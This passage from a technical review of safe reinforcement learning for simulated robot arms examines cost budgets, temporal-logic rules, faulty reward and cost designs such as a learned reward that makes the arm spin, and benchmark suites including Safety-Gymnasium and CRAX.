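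A specification should also define whether the limit applies during training or only to the finished policy. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for total-cost budgets usually aim for a safe policy at the end of training, whereas those for step-by-step limits typically try to guarantee safety during training as well. A factory arm that moves at random early in training could hit someone, and a budget that covers only the finished policy would not rule that out, although its formula might look identical to one that also covers training.

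### Rules in temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order of events. A laboratory arm might have to keep its fingertip out of a container until the lid is open. A cost function that depends only on the fingertip's position can't express this, because the same position is forbidden before the lid opens and acceptable afterward.

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its formulas describe a whole sequence of states, using the ordinary words of logic (not, and, or) and operators for time. The ones that matter here are G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". A few examples:

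- G ¬H: the arm is never in hazard H.
- F T: the fingertip reaches target T at some point.
- G ¬H ∧ F T: the arm reaches the target and never enters the hazard.
- ¬B U A: B doesn't happen until A has happened.

The last formula is slightly stronger than its English version. In the standard definition of "until", A has to happen eventually, so an episode in which the lid never opens breaks the rule even if the fingertip stays away from the container. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement. The standard logic also describes infinite sequences, so a 200-step episode requires a version for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means "before the episode ends".

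A learning algorithm can work with such a rule once the state includes some memory. For the container, the state needs only one extra yes-or-no entry, which records whether the lid has opened. The cost is 1 if the fingertip enters the container while the entry is "no", and 0 otherwise. Adding the remaining budget to the state works the same way, except that the memory holds a number instead of whether an event has happened.

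A formula is either true or false for each episode, so a brief violation counts the same as a long one. The rule G ¬H is false in every episode of policy A and true in 95% of policy B's. To judge a policy, the designer still has to choose how often the rule must hold. Requiring G ¬H with probability 1 is the same as forbidding contact, and requiring it with probability 0.9 is the same as the 10% limit in the table. Temporal logic therefore adds little for plain obstacle avoidance, but it becomes useful when a rule involves order, conditions or several stages.

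Wachi and colleagues cover these rules only briefly. They consider the rules a good way to bring human knowledge into learning. They also mention attempts to state constraints in ordinary language, which is easier for most people to write but much harder to check.

As Skalse and Abate point out, linear temporal logic is also limited to describing what does happen, so it can't express rules about what could have happened. One such rule is "always be able to return to the starting position", which an arm can satisfy without ever returning. Computation tree logic, a related logic, can express many rules of this sort.

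If an arm's elbow is a centimetre from a hazard and moving too fast to stop, the arm has not yet broken the rule "never enter the hazard", but it has already broken the rule "never enter a state from which the hazard is unavoidable". Skalse and Abate suggest that instructions to avoid risky states, as well as unsafe ones, may be more reliable when a simulator underestimates the danger. An ordinary reward can express such a rule for any one environment, but somebody first has to work out which states are risky. That is feasible for a two-link arm and a fixed hazard, but much harder for an arm in unfamiliar surroundings.

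### What a budget of 25 allows

Many of these distinctions disappear if the budget is zero. Cost is never negative, so an average of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost. The mean budget, the per-episode budget, the limit on the probability of contact and the step-by-step limit then all forbid any contact.

There are reasons to permit some safety violations. An arm may start an episode in a hazard, before the policy has acted. Tomilin and colleagues also argue that perfect safety can be unattainable in some applications, such as a self-driving car among unpredictable pedestrians. They contrast this with a nuclear reactor, where no error is tolerable. The budget in CRAX is therefore adjustable, although the standard results use 25 for every task.

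On Reach, the amount of contact that a budget of 25 allows depends on β, and Tomilin and colleagues don't give its value. If β is 1, a policy counts as safe when it averages fewer than 25 contact steps per episode, which is about half a second out of four. If β is 5, the average must be below 5 steps, and if β is 0.5, below 50.

The same budget is also stricter on longer tasks. An episode of Reach lasts 200 steps, while an episode of the suite's Velocity task, in which a robot must stay under a speed limit, lasts 2,000. If each step in violation counts as 1 toward the budget in both tasks, a budget of 25 allows the arm to be in a hazard for 12.5% of an episode, but the other robot can break the speed limit for only 1.25% of one.

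## What goes wrong when the reward or the cost is badly designed?

A budget limits how much cost a policy may incur, but it doesn't help if the cost measures the wrong thing. A badly designed reward causes a similar problem, because training increases whatever reward the environment returns. Published work on reaching tasks includes examples of both, and the arm is simple enough that a reader can work out most of the errors on paper.

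### A learned reward and a spinning arm

Some tasks are hard to score with a formula, so researchers learn the reward from comparisons. A judge looks at two trajectories, which are records of what the robot observed and did in an episode, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward that matches the judge's choices. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on OpenAI Gym's Reacher and on two tasks in which a simulated arm helps a patient.

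Reacher already has a reward, so they could use it to compare episodes. They trained an expert policy on this true reward and recorded many episodes while replacing some of its actions with random ones. The share of random actions ranged from none to all, so the recordings ranged from skilled reaching to aimless movement. They then used the true reward to pick the better recording in every possible pair. The largest set had 324 recordings, which make 52,326 pairs.

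They fitted the network with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise choices:

P(judge prefers B to A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R is the sum of the learned rewards over a trajectory. If R(B) exceeds R(A) by 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that the judge prefers trajectory B to trajectory A. The prediction depends only on the difference, so a learned total is meaningful only when compared with another.

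The learned reward picked the right recording in 96.6% of the pairs that the network had not seen. But when Tien and colleagues trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target.

| Reward used to train the policy | Accuracy on unseen pairs | True reward per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 780 pairs | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4% |
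| Learned from 7,140 pairs | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5% |
| Learned from 52,326 pairs | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10% |
| True reward | n/a | −5.6 | 83% |

The reward learned from the largest set gave the spinning policy a total of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, averaged over three seeds.

The largest set produced the worst true reward but the highest success rate of the three learned rewards. The likely explanation is the penalty on squared torques, which is not scaled down by a weight of 0.1 in the version of Reacher that Tien and colleagues describe. If episodes last the usual 50 steps and the fingertip is never more than about 0.4 m from the target, distance can account for at most about 20 of the 42.7 points lost, so the torque penalty must account for the rest.

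The reward network's inputs caused the spinning. The network received the eleven-number observation and the two torques, but the true reward depends only on the torques and the vector between fingertip and target. Tien and colleagues call the other eight numbers, which include the two angular velocities, distractors. In the recordings, states with a high reward happened to have slightly higher velocities, so the network learned to give a small bonus for speed.

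A small bonus for speed does little harm while speeds are low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learned reward at each step is minus the distance in metres plus 0.01 times the speed in radians per second. If no recording has a speed above 5 radians per second, the bonus is at most 0.05, and the distance term decides most comparisons. But an arm spinning at 50 radians per second gets a bonus of 0.5, which is more than the largest possible distance penalty of 0.4, so it scores higher than an arm at rest on the target, wherever its fingertip is.

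Besides speed, the network wrongly rewarded increases in one coordinate of the gap between fingertip and target and, at nearly every step, torque at one joint. But the velocities varied far more than the other inputs during spinning, so even a slight bonus for them added up.

Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the recordings apart from the new policy's behaviour, so they could measure how far training had moved the arm from familiar states. They used the classifier's outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. On Reacher, the divergence was much larger with the distractors than without them. The 96.6% accuracy was therefore measured on states that the trained arm mostly no longer visited.

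Removing all the distractors greatly improved the arm's performance, and removing them a few at a time improved it nearly linearly. Accuracy on unseen pairs also rose slightly, but across all the experiments it was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed.

Other remedies helped less. Enlarging the reward network improved performance on Reacher up to a point, after which performance fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for leaving familiar states, but this made the results worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the penalty. The policies also remained poor after 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and continuing training, even though this let the judge see the strange behaviour.

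### Errors in relevant inputs

Removing distractors requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant, and it can't fix a network that misuses a relevant one. In the feeding task, an arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so the signed gap between spoon and mouth shrank as the spoon got closer. The network learned to reward a smaller signed gap instead of a smaller distance. Moving the spoon past the mouth makes the signed gap negative, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon travels behind the patient's head. The policy trained on this reward succeeded in 60% of episodes, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

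A learned reward can also fail when its inputs omit relevant information. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward network, the arm learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward did not observe the food either, but it succeeded in 99% of episodes because the true reward still penalised every spill, which the reward network could not do without information about the food.

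CRAX's Reach task would pose the same problem for a learned cost because its observation doesn't include hazard positions. If the hazards moved between episodes, a cost learned from that observation could only reflect where hazards tend to be.

In the third task, scratching an itch on a patient's arm, the learned reward almost never worked. More data, a larger network and clean inputs did not help. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues gave the network one extra input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

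### A limit that points the wrong way

A person can also make this kind of mistake in a formula. The position-constrained Reacher of Dai and colleagues is meant to keep the fingertip away from the target. Its printed formulas are

r = −‖x_pos‖ − effort penalty

c = ‖x_pos‖², with a total below 400 over 300 steps

The description of the cost defines x_pos as the fingertip's position. In the reward, x_pos has to be the position relative to the target, because otherwise the reward would lead the fingertip to the same point in every episode. If x_pos is also relative to the target in the cost, the mean squared distance must be below 400/300, or 1.33, so a stationary fingertip must be within 1.15 units of the target. The cost then limits how far the fingertip may be from the target, and every move towards the target improves both reward and cost.

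If the cost instead measures the fingertip's position relative to the base, the limit keeps the fingertip near the base and conflicts with the reward only when the target is far from the base. Neither version keeps the fingertip away from the target.

A missing minus sign is one possible explanation. Dai and colleagues also built a task in which a cart balances a pole and has to keep away from its starting point. The cost in that task, −‖x_pos‖², has the minus sign, and its total over 300 steps must be below −50, so the mean squared distance from the start has to exceed 1/6. A cart that holds still must stay at least 0.41 units away, which matches the task's description.

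Adding a minus sign to Reacher's cost would leave the constraint with no effect, because the total would never be above zero and so would always be below the limit of 400. The limit would have to change as well, but the table of training settings also gives it as 400. Dai and colleagues can't have run a version in which the constraint had no effect, because all seven algorithms reached the region near the limit on Reacher, and between 14% and 68% of their updates there broke it.

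The mismatch is in the printed description, and the program may have used a different formula, so the reader can't tell which behaviour the successful policies learned.

Even with both signs corrected, a sum of squared distances would be a poor way to keep the fingertip away from the target. Suppose the arm has 0.1 m links and the designer wants the fingertip to stay 5 cm from the target. Holding it there for 300 steps gives a sum of 300 × 0.05², or 0.75, so the designer sets that as the minimum. But the arm can also reach 0.75 by holding its fingertip 10 cm away for 75 steps and resting it on the target for the other 225. Ignoring travel and effort, the first policy loses 15 points of reward to distance and the second loses only 7.5. A learning algorithm would therefore favour the second, which keeps the fingertip on the target for three quarters of the episode. A cost of 1 for each step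 within 5 cm of the target, with a budget of zero, would match the written requirement much better.

### Goals inside the unsafe regions

Even when the reward and cost formulas are sound, the placement of goals and unsafe regions can make a task impossible to complete safely. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a two-link arm on four goals and tested it on eight others. Their method reuses what the arm learned on earlier goals to learn new ones faster. The workspace contains six round unsafe regions with a radius of 0.06 m, and four of the eight test goals are each at the exact centre of an unsafe region.

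| Test goals (m) | In an unsafe region? | Within reach of a 0.2 m arm? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.22, 0) and (−0.22, 0) | Yes, at the centre | No, 2 cm too far |
| (0, 0.22) and (0, −0.22) | No | No, 2 cm too far |
| (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) | Yes, at the centre | Yes |
| (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) | No | Yes |

If the links are 0.1 m long, the assumption used for the last column, the arm can reach only two of the eight goals exactly without entering an unsafe region. Two of the four training goals, (0.14, 0) and (−0.14, 0), are at the centres of unsafe regions.

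The reward at each step is 1 − 4d, where d is the distance in metres from fingertip to goal. Four of the eight goals are each at the centre of an unsafe region whose edge is 0.06 m away. A safe policy can hold the fingertip at that edge and collect 0.76 of the full reward without reaching the goal. At these four goals, a reward above 0.76 means the fingertip is inside the unsafe region. A higher average reward over all eight goals could therefore come from better control or from more violations.

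The constraint itself is looser than it looks. Each step in an unsafe region adds −0.1 to a discounted sum, which must not fall below −0.1. With their discount factor of 0.9, this is the same as

Σ 0.9^t ≤ 1, summed over the steps t spent inside

A single step inside the unsafe region at the start uses up the whole allowance. But if the fingertip enters at step k and stays, the sum is about 10 × 0.9^k, which drops below 1 when k is 22. In a 500-step episode, the fingertip can therefore stay outside until step 22, then remain in the unsafe region for the other 478 steps, and the policy still satisfies the constraint as measured from the start.

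The formula even rewards entering late. Ignoring travel time, waiting at the edge for the whole episode earns a discounted reward of 7.60, while waiting and then entering at step 22 earns 7.84. A single step inside at the start would add the same amount, so one early step counts for practically as much as 478 late ones.

In practice the algorithm is stricter, because it re-estimates the weight on the constraint during the episode from the arm's current state. If the constraint applies at every step, an arm that is already inside and would stay there has a discounted sum of −1, ten times the allowance. A plan to enter 22 steps from now would pass, but would fail at the next check, when entry is 21 steps away.

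The placement of the goals may be deliberate. In a navigation task from the same paper, one of two buttons is inside a trap, and in two of the four versions that button carries the larger reward. The robot can skip it and still reach its goal. Feng and colleagues report that their method avoided rewards inside unsafe regions, while two earlier transfer methods did not. The arm task makes sense as a test of whether a method gives up reward to stay safe, but it is much less useful as a test of whether an arm can reach safely, since no method could both reach the goal and stay safe at half of the test goals.

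### Costs before contact

Most of the costs described so far are zero until the arm touches a hazard, which keeps their meaning clear but makes learning harder. An elbow that passes 1 mm from a hazard has the same cost as one that passes 10 cm away, so the cost doesn't indicate when the policy is close to a violation.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested two standard algorithms with such a cost: CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which checks an estimate of the constraint at each update, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty weight to PPO. They used mobile robots from Safety Gym rather than robot arms. Both algorithms brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither eliminated violations when the limit was zero, even after training had settled.

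One response is to set the cost limit below zero. A limit of −1 is impossible to meet, so it forces CPO to optimize only for lower cost. CPO then had no violations, but its reward dropped significantly. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

He and colleagues also tried a cost that applies before contact:

c_t = max(d_{t−1} − d_t, 0)

where d_t is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t. The robot incurs a cost whenever it gets closer, by the amount that it gets closer. CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. The same formula therefore suited one algorithm and harmed the other.

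On an arm, this formula alone would also rate some collisions as safer than approaches that never make contact. An arm that starts 10 cm from a hazard, moves into it and rests there has a total cost of 0.10, because the distance stops changing on contact. An arm that moves from 10 cm to 6 cm away three times, without touching anything, has a total cost of 0.12.

A cost based on the arm's distance from the hazard at each step avoids that problem. For example, it could rise steadily from 0 at 5 cm from the hazard to 1 on contact. Resting in the hazard would then add 1 to the cost at each step. But the budget would now also limit time spent near the hazard. An arm that rests 2.5 cm away for 170 steps would have a cost of 85 and exceed a budget of 25 without any contact. If the target is close to a hazard, this cost may rule out the only way to reach it.

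*AutoCost* adds a second cost to the original one during training, but ranks the results by the original cost alone. A small neural network with 41 adjustable numbers computes the second cost, and an evolutionary search chooses those numbers. The search starts with 50 random candidates, trains both algorithms with each, keeps the five with the fewest violations and alters them at random to make the next generation. *AutoCost* reports that policies trained with the resulting cost had no violations in any of its test environments, with reward comparable to the originals.

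The search requires 100 training runs per generation. A PPO run took 13 minutes on Reach. At that rate, each generation would take about 22 hours on one graphics processor, so the search would be practical for a two-link arm.

A designer can also use distance in the algorithm instead of in the cost. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use the signed distance to the safety boundary to correct each policy update, and they state that this preserves the solutions of the original constrained problem. They tested the method on navigation and locomotion. If it works as well on arms, a designer could keep the simple contact cost and its budget. Making the contact penalty very large is riskier. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) points out that heavy penalties early in training can leave a robot stuck in over-cautious behaviour.

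### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

A designer who can't write a constraint down may be able to demonstrate it. The learning program is given the reward and demonstrations from an expert who obeys the unstated constraint. It searches for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. Because the expert didn't choose that behaviour, something about it was presumably forbidden.

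The two-link arm shows how much depends on which constraints the program considers. Suppose the hazard is again at (0.1, 0), the target is at (0.1, 0.1), and the arm starts stretched out along the x-axis. The easiest motion leaves the first link in place, with the elbow in the hazard, and swings the second link up by 90°. A careful expert instead raises the first link by 90° and bends the elbow 90° the other way.

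If the expert turns both joints at the same rate, the second link stays horizontal and the fingertip follows the same arc as in the easy motion. A program that models only forbidden fingertip positions could not distinguish the two routes, so it would have to treat the extra effort as clumsiness. A program that models the whole arm could explain the extra effort, but it could not determine from one demonstration which of the avoided positions were hazardous.

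More demonstrations would narrow this down only where a hazard affects the expert's choices. If the expert would have no reason to pass through a hazard's location on the way to the demonstrated targets, it behaves the same with or without the hazard. The program might then send the arm through that hazard on the way to a new target.

### Telling a bad reward from bad training

When a trained arm behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the algorithm may have failed to maximise it. Researchers can tell which on a small task with a known true reward. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning policy a total of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4, so the fault was in the reward and not the algorithm.

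Tien and colleagues found the opposite pattern on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot runs. With the largest set of comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward again did badly, with a true reward of 1,237 against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But this time the better policy also scored higher on the learned reward, at 816 against 191, so training had failed to find behaviour that would have scored well on the learned reward.

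Both checks need a good policy to compare against, and Tien and colleagues had one because they could train on the true reward. When people's judgements are the only guide, an engineer could record a competent demonstration and check whether the learned reward scores it above the trained policy. If it doesn't, more training is unlikely to help.

An even simpler check is possible when the positions of the unsafe regions are known. Before training starts, a designer can calculate the distance from each of Feng and colleagues' goals to the nearest unsafe centre with a few lines of arithmetic. For a physical arm working among people, however, nobody has a complete list of unsafe positions to check against.

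## Which benchmark suites are standard, and which include an arm?

Several of the faulty limits described above come from safe reaching tasks that researchers wrote themselves. A benchmark suite, which is a published set of tasks, robots and scoring rules, makes such faults less likely to persist. When many groups use the same code, somebody is likely to notice a cost with the wrong sign. Safety-Gymnasium is the closest to a standard suite in safe reinforcement learning, but its main tasks use mobile and walking robots. A few smaller or newer suites include an arm, though several groups that test safety on a reaching arm have built their own task instead.

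### What a suite standardises

A safety suite returns the reward and the cost as separate numbers at every step, so each algorithm can combine them differently and researchers can still measure both. If an environment subtracts the cost from the reward and reports only the result, readers can't tell whether a low score means the robot was slow or dangerous.

Most suites also define difficulty levels. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a robot on a construction site only has to stop at marked positions at level 0. At level 1 it must also avoid hazardous areas, and level 2 adds exhaust fans to avoid. In CRAX, each task has one main setting that changes with the level. For the arm, it is the number of hazards. For walking robots under a speed limit, it is the limit, which falls from the speed of an unconstrained robot at level 1 to half that speed at level 3. Tomilin and colleagues want most existing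 methods to learn something useful at the lowest level, while the highest leaves room for improvement.

Suites usually come with baseline algorithms, but two implementations of the same algorithm can behave very differently. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares new versions of four algorithms with older code. One is FOCOPS, which limits how far each update may change the policy. On a task where a simulated car presses buttons, the original FOCOPS code earned 53% of the reward of unconstrained PPO, with a cost six times the limit. The new version earned 4% of PPO's reward, with a cost 1.2 times the limit. Depending on which version they tested, researchers could conclude that FOCOPS is highly unsafe or that it barely learns the task.

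The last part is a scoring rule, which usually ranks the policies that stay within the cost budget by their reward. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task with a budget of 25, CPO had a reward of 20.52 and a cost of 27.44, while TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty weight during training, had a reward of 18.99 and a cost of 22.87. TRPO-Lagrangian ranks higher because CPO exceeded the budget. With a budget of 28, the same results would put CPO first, although both algorithms would then have aimed at the higher limit.

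Averaging over tasks can hide failures. Ji and colleagues report that every safe algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, in which robots must stay below a speed limit. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this is true only of the average over six robots, which was 0.98 times the limit, while its cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit.

They also summarise each implementation by dividing its average reward by its average cost, which is harder to defend. If a policy's cost falls from 10 to 5 and its reward stays the same, its ratio doubles, even though both costs are well within a budget of 25.

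A shared budget doesn't guarantee a real test of safety either. On a CRAX task where a humanoid has to duck under a low ceiling, PPO has the best passing score at level 1 even though it doesn't account for the constraint.

### The main suites

The table lists seven suites by year. Most measure safety with a cost. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the torques a robot may apply, so its benchmark has no cost budget.

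| Suite | Year | Robots | Tasks | Safety limit | Arm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 2019 | Point robot, car, four-legged robot | Reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing boxes | Average cost per episode | No |
| safe-control-gym | 2021 | Cart-pole, quadrotors | Control with disturbances | Limits on states and controls | No |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | Mobile robots | Navigation | Cost separate from reward | No |
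| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | Safety Gym's three robots, a racing car, walking robots, robotic hands | Navigation, speed limits, catching a ball | Average cost per episode, budget 25 | Hands, but no arm in the 2023 paper |
| GUARD | 2023 | Mobile, walking and flying robots, arms | Reaching goals, pushing, chasing | Cost separate from reward | Yes |
| Action-constrained benchmark | 2023 | Two-link arm, three walking or running robots | Reaching and locomotion | Limit on every action, no budget | Yes |
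| CRAX | 2026 | Rolling sphere, six walking or running robots, two-link arm | Navigation, locomotion, reaching | Average cost per episode, budget 25 | Yes |

### Safety Gym and the missing arm

Ray, Achiam and Amodei published Safety Gym at OpenAI in 2019. The suite does not include an arm, although OpenAI's announcement used a factory arm to explain why learning robots need safety constraints. Its three robots drive or walk around on a floor to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards and fragile vases.

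Kovač and Farkaš (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, tried to fill this gap because they were interested in robots that work with people. They first tried to import Reacher from OpenAI Gym, which runs on the same physics simulator as Safety Gym, MuJoCo. They gave up because Safety Gym needed old versions of Python and of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, along with many other packages. They then tried to connect Safety Gym to CoppeliaSim, a common robot simulator, but the software was incompatible.

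In the end they kept only Safety Gym's algorithms and replaced its environments with an existing simulation of the Panda, an arm with seven joints. The simulation runs on a different physics engine, PyBullet. They put an obstacle on the table in front of the target and counted collisions as cost.

The pilot experiment compared PPO with a constrained version that adjusts a penalty weight on the cost, using two kinds of action for each. In one, the policy chose how far to move the tip of the arm in each of three directions, and the program worked out the joint angles. In the other, the policy directly chose the change in each of the seven joint angles.

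| What the policy controls | Average cost, PPO | Average cost, constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the tip | 17.6 ± 1.3 | 11.9 ± 3.6 |
| Seven joint angles | 23.8 ± 5.0 | 17.0 ± 1.9 |

The constraint reduced the average cost by 32% with tip control and by 29% with joint control. Kovač and Farkaš report that the constrained version took longer to learn but eventually performed the task equally well.

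Controlling the arm's tip instead of its joints reduced the safety cost of ordinary PPO by 26%, almost as much as adding the constraint did. The arm also learned about twice as fast. An engineer who wants fewer collisions might therefore get much of the benefit without a safe learning algorithm.

The constrained arm still hit the obstacle. All four figures are below 25, so if they are costs per episode, even the unconstrained policies would meet Safety-Gymnasium's budget. Training was also short, at most 200,000 steps compared with 500 million for each run in CRAX. Kovač and Farkaš present the experiment as a pilot to check whether the software works, and list a proper representation of the obstacle among the things still to add. The results are decent evidence that Safety Gym's algorithms can run on an arm, but weak evidence about how safe they make it.

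### safe-control-gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym

Two other suites appeared while Safety Gym's software was ageing. One of them, safe-control-gym (2021), includes small quadrotor drones and a cart that balances a pole. It supplies symbolic models, which are the robots' equations of motion in a form that a program can manipulate. Control engineers design conventional controllers from such equations, so researchers can use the suite to compare learned policies with older methods.

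According to Ji and colleagues, the suite can also disturb the robot's inputs, its state or its inertial properties, such as its mass. This kind of test would be valuable for an arm. If an arm's moment of inertia is twice what the policy experienced in training, the same braking torque slows the arm half as quickly, so it turns through twice the angle before it stops. An arm that used to stop 2 cm short of a hazard might then hit it. The suite has no arm, however, so anyone who wants to run this test on a reaching task has to build it.

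Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022), by Sven Gronauer, is a navigation suite. It uses the Bullet physics engine instead of MuJoCo, as do Kovač and Farkaš, whose Panda experiment shows that Bullet can simulate arms. These early suites therefore lacked arms because of the tasks their designers chose, not because of limits in the simulators.

### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium largely repairs and extends Safety Gym. The older suite controls MuJoCo through mujoco-py, which its developers stopped updating after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. Kovač and Farkaš might have been able to use the Reacher environment they wanted if Safety-Gymnasium had been available when they started.

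Ji and colleagues also describe faults in Safety Gym that affect results. One of its simulated range sensors couldn't detect low objects, so a robot could hit something that was missing from its observations. The suite also reduced the cost at each step to 0 or 1 by default, so a robot that knocked over a vase while standing in a hazard incurred the same cost as one that only stood in the hazard, and a hard collision incurred no higher cost than a light touch.

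If two simultaneous violations cost 2 rather than 1, a budget of 25 runs out after 13 such steps instead of 25. Two papers that count simultaneous violations differently can therefore both report an average cost below 25 while applying different safety requirements.

The new suite added a racing car and a four-legged "ant" to the navigation robots, along with speed-limit tasks for standard walking robots and more realistic camera images. Some tasks split one body among several learning programs, so that one might control an ant's front legs and another its back legs. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments, none of which involves a reaching arm. They caution that simulation results may not transfer to complex real applications, and they list transfer to physical robots as future work.

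The closest thing to an arm is a set of tasks with two robotic hands, modelled on the commercial Shadow Hand. A ball drops near the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand. The safety limit applies to one joint of the forefinger, which can turn 20° to either side but is allowed only 10°. Each step outside that range has a cost of 1. A stricter version limits three joints of the same finger.

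This is a posture limit, and the observation has 398 numbers, so the task is far more complicated than Reacher in most ways. In one version the hands stay in place. In another, the policy can move and turn each hand as a whole, but no arm carries it. The task therefore has no elbow that could swing into a hazard, which is the problem that makes a reaching arm interesting for safety. Tomilin and colleagues call this part of the suite Safe Isaac Gym, after the simulator it runs on, and count two sets of manipulation tasks in it.

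### Arms in GUARD and in the action-constrained benchmark

GUARD (2023) includes robot arms with three and six joints. The CRAX paper's comparison of suites omits GUARD, so a reader could mistake Reach for the first arm task in a safety suite.

Kasaura and colleagues use the two-link Reacher for seven of their 13 test conditions. In one of the seven, the only limit is the usual torque range of −1 to 1. The other six add a limit that applies at every step. If a₁ and a₂ are the torques at base and elbow, w₁ and w₂ are the angular velocities of the two joints, and θ₂ is the elbow angle, the added limits are:

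- a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05, a limit on overall torque
- w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ ≤ 0.3, 1 or 3, a limit on total mechanical power, which gives three separate conditions
- max(w₁a₁, 0) + max(w₂a₂, 0) ≤ 1, a limit on power that ignores braking
- a₁² + 2a₁(a₁ + a₂) cos θ₂ + (a₁ + a₂)² ≤ 0.05, a torque limit that depends on the elbow angle

An arm can satisfy one kind of power limit while breaking the other. Suppose the limit is 1 unit, and the base motor delivers 2 units while the elbow motor brakes, which counts as −1.5. The total power is 0.5, which is within the limit. If braking doesn't count, the power is 2, which exceeds it.

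In the last formula, the limit varies with the arm's posture. If only the base motor is on, it may use up to 11% of full torque when the arm is straight and 16% when the elbow is at a right angle. When the second link is folded back along the first, the formula places no limit on the base torque.

None of these limits keeps the arm out of a particular region. Zero torque satisfies all six, so the arm always has a permitted action, whereas a fast-moving arm near a hazard may have no action that keeps it out. Kasaura and colleagues note that action limits can prevent collisions with obstacles in other applications, but their benchmark assumes that the permitted torques are already known.

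The limits hold throughout training because the program replaces any forbidden pair of torques the policy outputs with a permitted pair before the arm moves. There are no violations to count, so the benchmark compares only reward and computing time.

Learning from corrected actions is the difficult part. With the first limit, the permitted torques form a disc of radius 0.22. If the policy proposes (0.5, 0) or (0.9, 0), the program replaces it with the nearest permitted pair, (0.22, 0). The arm moves the same way in both cases, so the algorithm gets no indication of whether to raise or lower its proposal.

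The algorithms in the benchmark also use a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. An earlier approach trains the critic only on corrected torques but improves the policy using the critic's estimates for uncorrected torques, which were not in its training data. With TD3, a standard learning algorithm, this approach had an average reward of −4.65 under the first torque limit. Training the critic on the policy's uncorrected torques instead raised the reward to 17.81, and adding a penalty for uncorrected torques that broke the limit raised it to 19.70. Under the limits on total power, the rewards from the two ways of training the critic differed by less than 1 point.

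Kasaura and colleagues ran 13 algorithms with ten seeds each and concluded that this simple approach, with the penalty, performs about as well as more specialised methods. Some specialised methods solve an optimisation problem inside the neural network at every update, which takes much longer without clearly improving the reward. Faster methods that shrink a forbidden action towards the centre of the permitted region were often competitive, but one of them scored only −2.26 when combined with soft actor-critic under the limit that depends on the elbow angle.

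The same results show that a limit doesn't have to conflict with the task. TD3 scored 17.57 without the extra torque limit, about 2 points less than the best TD3 version with the limit. Perhaps smaller torques make it easier to hold the fingertip still. These conditions test whether an algorithm can learn under a restriction, but some of them are poor measures of how much performance an arm must give up for safety.

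### CRAX and the case for speed

CRAX (2026) takes its navigation and velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and adds four new tasks, including Reach. It includes seven safe learning algorithms. It also offers camera images, which could in principle let the arm locate the hazards, but no method learned a useful policy for Reach from them.

The main argument for CRAX is speed. Safety-Gymnasium's main tasks run on ordinary processors, while CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues compared the two suites on identical hardware, using three tasks they share: a rolling robot that seeks goals, and an ant and a humanoid under speed limits. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies running, but its speed levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and it ran out of memory with more than 256 copies. At its peak, CRAX ran 25 to 180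 times as many steps per second.

The speed difference matters most for large experiments. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of training runs takes two weeks in CRAX and would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. This estimate is conservative, since it implies a speedup of about 26 times, near the bottom of the measured range. None of the three tasks compared involves an arm, because Safety-Gymnasium has no counterpart to Reach.

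Tomilin and colleagues tested whether CRAX, the faster simulator, gives results similar to Safety-Gymnasium's on the ant task, where they could match the speed limit and episode length. They trained one algorithm in both suites for two million steps with ten seeds. In both, the reward approached 3,000 and the cost settled around the budget of 25. Training reached its final reward after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, but the two programs also used different network sizes and settings. The results are similar enough to suggest that the ant task is broadly the same in both suites.

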